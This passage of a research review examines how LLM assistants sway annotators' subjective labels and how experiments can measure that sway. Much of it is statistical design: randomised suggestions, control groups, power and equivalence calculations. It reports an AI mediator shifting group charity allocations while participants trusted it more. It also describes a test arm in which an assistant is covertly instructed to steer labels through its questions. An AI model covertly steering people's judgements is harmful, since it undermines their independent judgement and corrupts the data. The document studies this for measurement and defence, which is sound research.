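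The AI didn't significantly increase agreement within groups, but it changed the share given to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred discussions with the AI and trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI shifted the result. Their main reason was that the AI made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the survey nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

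The evidence of steering is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the largest of many differences between charities usually overstates the true effect. Still, a shift of a few points in the same direction on thousands of items would matter in annotation.

A mediator raises a different problem because it can produce agreement that people interpret differently. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might agree on, and another predicts how much each participant will like them. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. In a later essay, *Can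 AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the system's developers describe its main role as producing statements of common ground for participants to approve.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes an evaluation of an AI mediator with more than 5,700 participants. About 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less polarised afterwards. The AI's statements also included dissenting views rather than reflecting only the majority's. Zaghouani reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus.

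In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) accepts the result but calls its meaning "underdetermined". High ratings could mean that people had worked through their differences, or only that the AI had found wording nobody minded. All five annotators of the blender review might approve the statement "The reviewer comments drily on what a cheap product can do" and still disagree about whether the comment is mockery. If a team recorded that statement as the group's reading, the data would not show the disagreement, even though nobody had changed their mind.

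Flechtner proposes checking for shared reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from research on citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate, and take the gap between the two correlations:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

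If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, the gap is 0.6. A group in which this gap was typical would score −0.2 out of a maximum of 1. A high score doesn't require agreement, because two people who weigh the considerations in opposite ways and want opposite policies also have a small gap. In annotation, a similar index could compare how alike people's reasons are with how alike their labels are, to distinguish a group that understands its disagreement from one that has hidden it.

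### Whether models can predict how others label

Besides asking questions, a discussion partner could tell Ben how readers who hear mockery in the review understand it. That is useful only if people actually read it that way. Researchers have tested models' understanding of other views against labels from real annotators.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, examined whose views models express by default. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, with no assigned role. The researchers compared each label with those of individual annotators. The annotators' gender, race and education made little difference. On a scale where 0.5 means that a model agrees equally with two groups, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The favoured group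 also varied, with models agreeing more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern. Their finding is good evidence against a consistent demographic bias in these tasks, but weaker evidence about minority readings, which exist within every group. If two groups both split 70–30 in the same direction on every text, a model that always gives the majority label will match 70% of the people in each group but never express the reading that the other 30% hold.

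Disagreement among people was the strongest predictor of how well models matched individuals, and the match was worst on the texts that divided people most. This is partly unavoidable, because a single label can match at most 60% of annotators on a text that splits them 60–40. A discussion partner with one default reading has the same limitation on the texts where annotators could most use another view.

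Researchers have tried to get more views out of a model by giving it a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested this on hate speech with three fairly small models. They told a model either to judge a comment as a member of a group, for instance as a woman, or to predict another group's judgement, for instance how women would see the comment, while answering as a man. The table shows how far paired groups agreed, corrected for chance. The first column of figures is for people, and the others are for the two best-performing set-ups.

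| Groups compared | Real annotators | Nemo, answering as each group | Llama 3.1, predicting the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Llama, for example, made men and women look more alike than they are. Piot and Parapar warn that agreement above the human level may mean that real differences have been understated. They suggest that Nemo may be the better choice where those differences matter, because its figures are close to the human ones except on ideology.

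However, a model's personas can disagree as often as real people do, but about different comments. If men and women disagree about the first two of ten comments and the personas disagree about the last two, both pairs agree 80% of the time, but the personas reproduce none of the real disagreements. Other results in the paper suggest that Nemo has this problem or a worse one. Its personas matched the opposite group's actual majority label no better than chance, with scores between −0.10 and −0.02, and did no better against the majority label of all annotators. Real men and women agree much more than that, so a persona that had captured women's views would also have matched men's fairly often.

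Llama's predictions were more accurate, with scores of 0.39 to 0.51 against the group it was predicting. Role-play seems to have been part of the problem. When Llama answered as a woman, its labels barely matched the overall majority (0.04), but when it answered as a woman predicting men's views, the score rose to 0.39. An assistant might therefore do better to describe how forum regulars could read a post than to pretend to be one. This suggestion is based on one model with 8 billion parameters, and the other two models didn't benefit consistently. Larger current models could behave differently.

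Personas can also collapse into a few types. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Llama 2, an older model, played the annotators of a dataset of tweets about Brexit. Agreement among the personas, measured by alpha, was between 0.58 and 0.81 depending on the model's randomness setting, compared with 0.35 among the real annotators. In a second dataset, about abuse directed at chatbots, one persona resembled seven of the eight real annotators to some degree, while six of the other personas resembled none.

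Using several models adds some variety. Flechtner compared groups of five AI agents with members of citizens' assemblies on the same survey questions. The average distance between two people's answers was 18.8, and between two agents' answers about 6.5. Most groups were copies of one model with its randomness turned off, which makes similar answers likely, but groups that mixed models from different developers still reached only about 9.5. When Flechtner gave agents value profiles based on clusters of real participants, the distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level. Personas can evidently exaggerate differences as well as reduce them, so an annotator may encounter a persona with more extreme views than anyone in the actual pool.

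### Why a group average isn't anyone's view

Models do better when the task is to estimate a group's average. *From Fallback to Frontline* defines the target as the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. It compares estimates by people and by LLMs with answers from at least 50 members of the relevant group for each of 120 comments. For women's views, a single LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

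This standard is lower than it sounds, because individual labels are a poor way to estimate an average. If 60% of a group would say yes, one member's label gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Averaging k members' labels reduces the error to 0.24 ÷ k, so an average of three to five labels is only as accurate as an estimate that misses by 22 to 28 percentage points. On such a comment, a model that estimated the share at 85% would do about as well as four people, even though it presented a close split as a near-consensus.

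The LLM's advantage is that it gives nearly the same estimate every time, while people's estimates vary a lot from one person to the next. But if the LLM's estimate is wrong, asking again won't help, and the paper warns that a consistent error could reinforce a single view of the group.

A discussion partner also needs to know how groups differ on a given item, which is harder than estimating each group's average. A model could be roughly right about two groups across all comments and still miss the comments they disagree on. When the researchers tested this with men and non-binary people, human estimators did better than most of the LLMs.

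Turning on models' reasoning modes didn't reliably help. The models tended to drift from estimating how many people would find a comment toxic to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. This would be a particular problem for an assistant whose job is to reason about labels, because it might start by explaining how others read a post and end up judging whether they are right.

Even an accurate average doesn't show how each annotator judged a post or why. In the forum example, 90% of newcomers and 30% of regulars called the post hostile, so with equal numbers of each the average was 60%. A model that gave this figure would be right about the whole pool but would hide the gap between the groups. Even the correct figure for regulars wouldn't show which of them found the post hostile, or that one had seen "last game" used as a threat. Another annotator would learn much more from that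 reason than from the percentage.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings, using 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with others. The researchers found no significant evidence that predictions were worse for people who had labelled fewer texts, so collecting more labels from a dissenter may not solve the problem. They left out chat models after early trials showed no improvement at a prohibitive cost. But any method that infers one person's view from other people's has the least relevant evidence when that person is unlike them. An assistant that speaks for absent annotators will therefore probably be least reliable about minority readings, which a majority vote already discards.

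### From political opinions to labels

Most of the experiments on changing minds concern politics, where people may have held a position for years. An annotator usually sees a review for the first time and has no stake in it, which should make the label easier to move. The larger effects among unconfident people in the Stanford working paper are consistent with this. Annotators can also check the instructions and the text, which can protect them from being swayed when those sources settle the answer. For a subjective label, the instructions leave the answer open, so the annotator has neither that protection nor a long-held position to defend.

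The size of an effect on opinions is a poor guide to its size on labels. Opinion studies often use scales that can record small shifts, but a yes-or-no label changes only when a shift moves the annotator across the dividing line. If most annotators are close to undecided, a small push could change many labels.

Political experiments are also hard to compare with annotation because annotators make the same kind of judgement repeatedly. Participants in the experiments discuss one or a few issues, and the Stanford paper found that moderation hardly spread to issues that people hadn't discussed. Abortion and voter identification are separate questions, but a labelling project applies one definition to every item, so an annotator who picks up a stricter idea of sarcasm from one conversation can use it on the next thousand reviews.

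The direction of a model's influence doesn't carry over from politics to labelling either. Knowing that a model leans left on gun control doesn't help predict whether it will favour "sarcastic" for a blender review, so a team would have to test its assistant on the team's own labels. Results on labels also don't automatically extend to politics, and *From Fallback to Frontline* gives this caution about its findings on toxicity.

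The two kinds of evidence are most alike when the labels are political. An annotator deciding whether a post about immigration is hateful may draw on the same convictions as someone answering a survey about immigration. A model's political slant could then affect the label directly, and annotators with firm views on immigration might resist the model's influence more than they would when labelling a product review.

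## Experiments that can detect the influence

Annotators' answers about whether a model swayed them are unreliable. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people a chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. But the judgements people said they would have made without the advice still depended on which advice they had read, and in most comparisons they did so about as strongly as the actual judgements. Researchers therefore have to infer influence from the labels by comparing annotators who differ only in what the AI did.

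### Why an unaided group isn't enough

The obvious experiment is to randomly assign some annotators to see the model's labels and others to work alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops this idea for court decisions. A judge sees an AI recommendation only in randomly chosen cases, and researchers compare the judge alone, the judge with AI and the AI alone. This comparison works when later outcomes show which decisions were better, but subjective labels have no such outcomes.

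Suppose 40% of unaided annotators call a review sarcastic, and 60% do so when a model suggests "sarcastic". The extra 20 points could come from people who now notice sarcasm they had missed, or from people who copied the suggestion. *Closing the Loop* (2023), which tested GPT's explanations on people labelling sponsored social media posts, had this problem. Most groups of annotators agreed more with GPT when they had its explanations. The paper treats this as a sign of bias towards GPT's labels, but adds that GPT was usually accurate, so relying on it could also have improved the annotations. A larger sample would have measured the increase more precisely but would not have separated the two causes.

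### Choosing the suggestion at random

Researchers can separate them by showing every annotator a suggested label, chosen by coin toss from two plausible ones. For the same review, half see "sarcastic" and half see "not sarcastic". The coin toss contains no information about the review, so any systematic difference between the halves must come from the suggestion. If 70% choose "sarcastic" after the first suggestion and 30% after the second, the influence rate is the difference, 0.40. In the earlier copying calculation, this difference equals the copying probability a, whatever share of annotators would have said "sarcastic" on their own.

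That holds only if people copy both suggestions equally often. Adding an unaided group lets researchers estimate each copying rate separately. Suppose 60% say "sarcastic" without help, 72% after a suggestion of "sarcastic" and 36% after "not sarcastic". The first suggestion could change only the 40% who would have said "not sarcastic", and it changed the answers of 12 of those 40 points, so the copying rate was 30%. The second could change only the other 60%, and it changed 24 of those 60 points, so the copying rate was 40%. The influence rate of 0.36 is an average of the two copying rates, weighted by how many people each suggestion could change.

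Such differences are likely in practice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice affected many decisions, but had no effect when ChatGPT recommended taking a small reward immediately.

Krügel and colleagues randomly assigned participants moral advice that ChatGPT had written. To collect the advice, they asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save others, putting essentially the same question in different words and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of the six. When the sacrifice meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, the majority judgement depended on which side the advice took.

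Their analysis includes only the 767 of 1,851 participants who later correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice may be the ones it affected most, so the effect on all participants could be smaller. The analysis of an annotation experiment should include everyone who received a suggestion, whether or not they remember it.

Researchers can test whether annotators' judgements are independent of AI suggestions by randomising the suggestions they see. To learn whether annotators would stand by those judgements, researchers still need to have the same people label the same items without AI help some weeks later.

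### What random suggestions cost

If researchers attribute a label to a model that didn't produce it, they deceive their annotators. They need ethical approval and should explain the deception afterwards, which may make the annotators suspicious of future tasks. The labels the annotators produce are also poorly suited to a dataset, because the experiment deliberately pushed people in both directions. A team would normally run the experiment on a small set of items and keep the results separate from the dataset.

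Annotators may also notice that the suggestions seem arbitrary. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* describes a card game in which people received randomly ordered suggestions to answer "higher" or "lower". Several participants said the suggestions seemed arbitrary, which may have reduced their trust. In an annotation experiment, a similar loss of trust would lead researchers to underestimate the influence of a tool that people normally find reliable.

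One remedy is to suggest only labels that at least one person chose in an unaided trial, and to mix the randomised items with many ordinary ones. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* describes a general-knowledge experiment in which the advice came from earlier participants' answers but was presented as an LLM's. The advice conflicted with people's first answer on 38.57% of trials, and they changed their answer on 58.3% of those. They therefore changed more than a fifth of all their answers, yet accuracy rose only from 62.70% to 63.08%, which suggests that advice can have a large influence without making people much more accurate.

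Researchers can avoid deceiving annotators by using two models that label some items differently. For each of these items, the tool randomly chooses which model's label to show each annotator, so every suggestion is one that a model actually made. There may be plenty of suitable items, since the two LLMs in the sarcastic-speech project disagreed on about 26% of utterances. The tool should show labels without explanations, because one model might write more persuasively than the other. Researchers should also compare annotators who saw different labels for the same item, so that one model's tendency to choose "sarcastic" doesn't distort the result.

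This method measures influence only where the models disagree. Those items are probably harder than average, and people may follow suggestions more readily on them, so the result shouldn't be applied to the whole dataset. But they may include many of the items that annotators would interpret differently without the suggestions.

### Control groups for a conversation

If an assistant only asks questions, researchers have no suggested label to randomise, but they can record the annotator's label before and after the conversation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that if people see a recommendation before recording a first choice and then choose the same answer, no one can tell whether they would have chosen it anyway.

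Giving a label first can change how people respond to the AI's advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already made a decision seemed considerably sceptical of AI advice that contradicted it. Even those who rightly changed their minds weren't especially confident in their new answer. An experiment that asks for a label first may therefore understate how much the same model would influence people through pre-annotation.

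To find out which part of a conversation changes labels, researchers need to assign annotators at random to several groups that label the same items at the same time.

| Group | Between the first and final label | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel alone | An unrelated task of similar length | Slips and second thoughts |
| Write reasons alone | Annotators write down their reasons | The effect of putting reasons into words |
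| Human partner | A person asks questions | The effect of questioning by another person |
| Questioning AI | The ordinary assistant asks questions | The effect of this assistant |
| AI with a random leaning | The assistant tries to favour a randomly chosen label through its questions | How far questions can steer people |

Comparison with a human partner matters because people may react to any disagreement, whether it comes from a person or an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people changed 11.27% of their classifications when another person disagreed with them, and only 0.2% when the person agreed. When an AI disagreed, they changed 32.72%. Without the human comparison, researchers might have attributed all the changes to the AI.

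The human partners should follow the same rules as the assistant, including the ban on proposing labels. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the different rules rather than from talking to a person. Partners also have their own views, so researchers should record the partners' labels before the conversations.

In the last group, the coin toss decides which label an assistant favours in conversation. Half of the annotators talk to an assistant with a hidden instruction to favour "sarcastic", and half to one instructed to favour "not sarcastic", but neither assistant may name a label. The difference in final labels between the two halves is the influence rate for questioning. It measures how much an assistant could steer people if it had a leaning, but the ordinary assistant may have a weaker leaning or none. Researchers therefore also need the group that talks to the ordinary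 assistant, to find out whether its questions steer people in practice.

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI then always recommended the other country. This design measures how readily people give way when contradicted. But because the recommendation depends on each person's first choice, it can't show whether an AI would pull everyone towards one particular answer.

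### Counting flips in both directions

To test whether an ordinary assistant pulls people towards its own reading, researchers have to know that reading. Before the experiment, they should give the model the annotators' instructions and have it label every item several times, in separate conversations. They shouldn't show it anyone's label first, because chat models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. If the model's labels for an item vary, it has no clear reading of that item, so the item can't be used as evidence for or against the model's influence.

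Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that researchers can also record a model's recommendation when nobody sees it. This lets researchers count how often annotators who never talked to the model move towards its label.

In the following example, each group has 100 annotators whose first label differed from the model's and 100 whose first label matched it.

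| Group | Switched to the model's label | Switched away from it | Excess towards the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 15 points |
| Relabelled alone | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 3 points |

The dialogue accounts for 12 points (15 − 3). With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 23 points, even if every label is independent of the others. The experiment would give reasonable evidence of a pull towards the model, but only a rough idea of its strength.

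Subtracting the result for the group that relabels without AI matters because recording errors alone can produce an excess that looks like influence. Suppose 80% of annotators really agree with the model, and everyone has a 10% chance of recording the opposite label by mistake each time. On the first attempt, 74% of labels match the model's and 26% don't. When people label the items again, 9% of all labels switch towards the model's and 9% switch away. Because fewer labels differed from the model's to begin with, about 35% of those switch, compared with 12% of the labels that matched, which is an excess of 22 points.

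The excess also distinguishes an assistant that favours its own label from one that only prompts more changes. If 20 of the 100 dissenters and 17 of the 100 agreers had switched after talking to the AI, there would have been many more changes than with relabelling alone. But the excess of dissenters over agreers would still be 3 points with or without the AI, so there would be no sign that the assistant favoured its own label.

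### Items where the model is wrong

The 12 points could still reflect correction. If the model is usually right, an assistant that only helps people read more carefully will also move them towards the model's label. The experiment therefore needs items with a known answer that the model gets wrong, where careful reading should move people away from the model's label and influence should move them towards it. An excess of 12 points where the model is right and −10 where it is wrong would indicate correction, while an excess of 12 points on both would indicate influence.

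Finding enough errors may require running a good model on a large collection of texts with known answers. The model's errors may be on unusually difficult texts that people misread too, so the relabelling group has to work on the same texts.

The experiment also needs items with no single right answer, like the blender review. Researchers can choose items on which unaided annotators disagree with each other but each gives the same label again weeks later. If people hold settled views, a net shift towards the model's labels is hard to explain as the correction of mistakes. Perspectivists are also most concerned about influence on such items, to which results from factual items may not apply.

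Measuring accuracy alone can miss the AI's influence, even when every correct answer is known. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. One group worked alone, three saw AI recommendations in different forms, and one could explore evidence from the AI without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present.

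The same thing could happen with sarcasm. Suppose half of a set of reviews are sarcastic. One group correctly identifies 70% of the sarcastic reviews and wrongly marks 30% of the others. A second group identifies 80% and wrongly marks 40%. Both are right 70% of the time, but the first labels 50% of all reviews sarcastic and the second labels 60%. Benk and Miller measure this difference with the decision criterion:

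c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. The criterion is 0 for the first group and about −0.29 for the second. A lower criterion means people need less evidence to say "sarcastic". Participants who knew more about the task distinguished themes better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

### How many labels the experiment needs

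Suppose researchers want to detect an influence rate of 0.10, with 55% choosing "sarcastic" after one suggestion and 45% after the other. They want an 80% chance of detecting it, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of independent labels per group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error risk. The result is about 390. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

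Labels from one person aren't independent, because someone who readily labels text as sarcastic will do so throughout. If each annotator labels m items and the correlation between the same person's labels is r, researchers have to multiply the number of labels needed by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 760 labels from 38 annotators. Beck and colleagues used the same power and error risk to plan their emissions experiment. They estimated a multiplier of 1.25 from earlier data and concluded that they needed at least 2,750 annotators in all.

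Sharing items between annotators further raises the number of labels required, because labels of the same review also resemble one another. If five people in a group label each item and those labels have a correlation of 0.10, the multiplier increases by 4 × 0.10, to 2.35, and the requirement rises to about 920 labels from 46 annotators. Giving both groups the same items offsets some of this increase, because an obviously sarcastic review then affects both groups alike. But suggestions may work better on some reviews than on others, so results from 20 reviews would remain uncertain even with thousands of annotators.

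Testing for flips takes more labels than the totals suggest because the comparison involves four rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point excess in the earlier example, researchers would need about 180 labels in each of the four cells, or 720 altogether, before allowing for any correlation.

### Showing that there is no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the effect is small or that the experiment was too small to find it. For sarcasm, Khadar and colleagues found 5.3 points fewer flips with their assistant than in the human discussion experiment, with a p-value of 0.066. Their introduction describes this as "no difference", but these figures imply a 95% interval from about 11 points fewer flips with the assistant to slightly more flips, so a substantial difference remains possible.

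Benk and Miller's result for the AI without recommendations has the same limitation. This AI's effect on the decision criterion was −0.09, with a standard error of 0.06, and wasn't significant. The 95% interval, about −0.21 to 0.03, includes −0.19, the effect of a plain recommendation, so the experiment can't rule out that both designs lowered the criterion equally.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Before collecting data, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 5 percentage points. They can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5 points. The margin should depend on what the labels are for. A team that wants to know which of two themes is more common might tolerate a larger shift than one measuring a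 small change over time.

These tests need a lot of data. Suppose about half of annotators choose "sarcastic" and the AI has no effect. A test with 80% power to show that any difference is below 10 points needs about 430 independent labels per group, and a 5-point margin raises that to about 1,700. With 20 labels per person and the same correlation of 0.05, the test with the 5-point margin needs about 3,340 labels from 167 annotators in each group.

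### Practice and lasting influence

Practice can make annotators favour particular labels. When Markiewicz and colleagues had people relabel 30 dialogues after weeks of work without AI suggestions, the annotators marked the "Labeling" technique 46.4% more often and "Liking" 25.2% less often. Their time per text also fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and they were more certain of their answers. If a team had introduced a model between the two rounds, it could easily have attributed all these changes to the model. A second group that does the same amount of work without AI would show how much practice contributes.

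A model's influence may also continue after its suggestions stop. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people decide whether images of tissue showed a fictitious disease, according to which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI was always wrong about images with one particular mix of colours. In the first experiment, people helped by the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten images with that mix, while people without help misclassified 0.69. In the second experiment, people classified 60 images with the AI and went on making its errors when they then classified 25 without it.

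To look for this in annotation, researchers can compare how four groups label a final batch of new items. The percentages below are invented and assume that the model would suggest "sarcastic" for every item in that batch.

| Help on earlier batches | Help on the final batch | "Sarcastic" labels in the final batch |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | 55% |
| Yes | Yes | 65% |
| Yes | No | 48% |

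Seeing suggestions for the first time adds 15 points. Being used to them adds another 10, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. People who have lost the help still choose "sarcastic" 8 points more often than people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call the corresponding change in the quality of decisions the skilling effect, which can be positive or negative. In their full design, people start and stop receiving help at different times. This lets researchers follow each effect as the work goes on, but fewer people contribute to each comparison.

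Switching help on and off at random for each item would be cheaper, but it can bias the result. Annotators would label the unaided items after seeing suggestions on others, so in this example their unaided labels would probably be closer to 48% than to 40%, and the help would appear to have less effect than it did. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

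The direction of such changes is hard to predict. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their threshold further as the task went on. But in the repeated financial decisions studied in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people who considered themselves experts accepted less advice over time, even though the advice was always appropriate. A short experiment could therefore understate or overstate a model's influence over months of annotation.

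To test for lasting influence, researchers could give half the annotators a model that counts dry understatement as sarcasm and the other half a model that doesn't, provided the guidelines allow both. A week later, everyone would label new reviews without help. If the first half still called more understatement sarcastic than the second half did, they would have adopted their model's definition. Coin-toss suggestions wouldn't work for this test, because annotators can't learn a consistent definition from random labels.

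### Control groups that secretly use AI

Every comparison with unaided annotators assumes that they worked without AI. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at least a third of the crowdworkers in their study had used LLMs for a writing task, and the newer figure of 34% for free-text answers on Prolific is similar. No one seems to have measured how often crowdworkers use LLMs to choose labels.

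If annotators in the control group secretly use AI, their labels become more like those of the aided group. Suppose AI suggestions raise the share of "sarcastic" labels by 20 percentage points, but 30% of the control group consults a similar model and responds in the same way. The measured difference falls to 14 points, which takes about twice as many labels to detect as a 20-point difference. Researchers using an equivalence test could also wrongly conclude that AI has no influence, because some of the control group used it too.

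Experiments that randomise the suggested label are more reliable, since hidden chatbot use should be equally common whichever label annotators see. They still give a fair estimate of how much the displayed suggestion matters in that pool of workers. But they would understate the influence of AI as a whole, because some annotators may ignore the displayed suggestion and use their own chatbot's answer.

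Khadar and colleagues excluded people who gave answers from outside sources such as ChatGPT, or who answered much too fast to have typed the text themselves. AI use is harder to detect when people only click a label. A team could ask about AI use afterwards and promise that the answer won't affect payment. It could also have a small group label some of the same items under supervision. If the remote control group agreed with popular chatbots noticeably more than the supervised group did, hidden AI use would be a likely explanation, although the two groups might also differ in other ways.

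### A protocol for a small budget

Many teams can't afford several control groups but can pay for some unaided labels. The following plan uses 800 unaided labels, enough to detect an overall shift of roughly 10 points under the earlier assumptions.

1. Before the main work begins, draw 160 items at random and save the model's label for each, along with the model's version and instructions. Decide how large a shift would matter.
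2. Randomly choose 40 annotators to label 20 of these items each without help, so that every item receives five labels. They should do this before they see any suggestions, and report any AI use without losing pay.
3. Mix the same 160 items into the work of annotators who receive suggestions, and collect five aided labels for each.
4. Compare how often aided and unaided annotators chose the model's label, and give the confidence interval. Check each label separately too, since a stable average can conceal a large shift in one of them. Results for rare labels will be very uncertain.
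5. A few weeks later, have some of the aided annotators relabel the items that shifted most, together with some that didn't shift, without suggestions. If they return to the labels that unaided annotators chose, copying is a more likely explanation than correction.
6. Use only the unaided labels to evaluate models. Publish both sets of individual labels, and mark which ones came from people who had help.
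7. If a second model is available, find items outside the 160 on which the two models disagree, and randomly choose whose suggestion each annotator sees. This needs no extra labels and gives a direct estimate of the influence rate on those items.
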